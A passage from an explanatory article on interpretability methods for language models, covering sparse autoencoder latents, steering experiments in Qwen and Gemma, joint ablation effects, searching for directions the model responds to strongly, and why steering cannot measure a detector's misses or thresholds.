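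The sample is small. The Qwen latent was the only positive case among three that the researchers examined closely, and the Gemma latent is the only one from a second model. The researchers also screened 50 Qwen latents and found no further clear cases, partly because the text tended to break down at the intervention strengths that changed the style. Such mismatches may therefore be rare or hard to observe. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a study by Arad and others, which found that latents that respond clearly to a concept in the input rarely affect the output as clearly.

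Another of their experiments shows that removing latents one at a time can be misleading. Suppressing any one of three latents at a strength of 500 left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three at once sometimes replaced the ingredients with meaningless codes. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the model's state by about the same amount. Five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in 360 texts, though suppressing them damaged the writing in other ways. The model apparently needs at least one of the first three latents, so testing each alone would wrongly suggest that none matters.

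### Finding directions by the model's response

The methods so far find a candidate first and intervene later. The reverse is to search for directions that the model responds to strongly. If F(h) is the state that the model computes in a late layer from an early state h, one can look for the direction v of length 1 that maximises

‖F(h + rv) − F(h)‖

on average over many texts, with a fixed step size r. Mack and Turner did a search of this kind in 2024 and found that many of the resulting directions worked for steering.

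The idea is that a model with many overlapping features has to suppress small disturbances, or the features would interfere with each other. A small step in a random direction should have little effect, while an equally small step along a real feature should have a large one. A recent experiment tested this with known concepts in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers computed difference-of-means directions from matched prompts in English and Mandarin, in Python and Haskell, and in male and female versions. They then rotated the states of new prompts towards each direction and measured the change in the second-to-last layer.

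The differences of means had a strong effect at much smaller angles than random directions did. Latents from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random directions, even when they were active on the prompt. This suggests that the latents aren't the units the model computes with. However, the test favours features with broad effects, because a change of language affects nearly every word that follows, while a narrow latent might properly affect only a few.

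A direction found this way gives the usual linear detector, which outputs yes when h·v exceeds a threshold. A researcher would then label texts and look for a description, as with a latent. But the direction may not match any single concept. If the output in the eight texts depended on three times the first number plus the second, it would change fastest along the direction (0.95, 0.32). This detector has an AUROC of 1.0 for "legal" and 0.75 for negation, although the model uses both.

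### Misses and false alarms

If an intervention has a clearly larger effect than a control of equal size, later layers respond to that change, at least for the prompts and strengths tested. This doesn't show how often the detector is wrong. In the absorption example, one latent for negation was active on all four negated texts and another on only two, but both had the direction (0, 1). Adding this direction to a1 has the same effect whichever latent it came from, so steering can't reveal that the second latent misses half of the negations.

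Steering doesn't supply a threshold either. The steering strengths used in Qwen3-1.7B, 500 and 1000, are large relative to the hidden states' average length of about 1,600, so we can infer little from them about which natural values should count as a yes.

Researchers need both held-out labels and an intervention to call a detected property a feature in the strict sense, or to change the model's behaviour through it. They don't need an intervention test if they only use the detector to predict something, as with the probes that sent maths problems to cheaper models.
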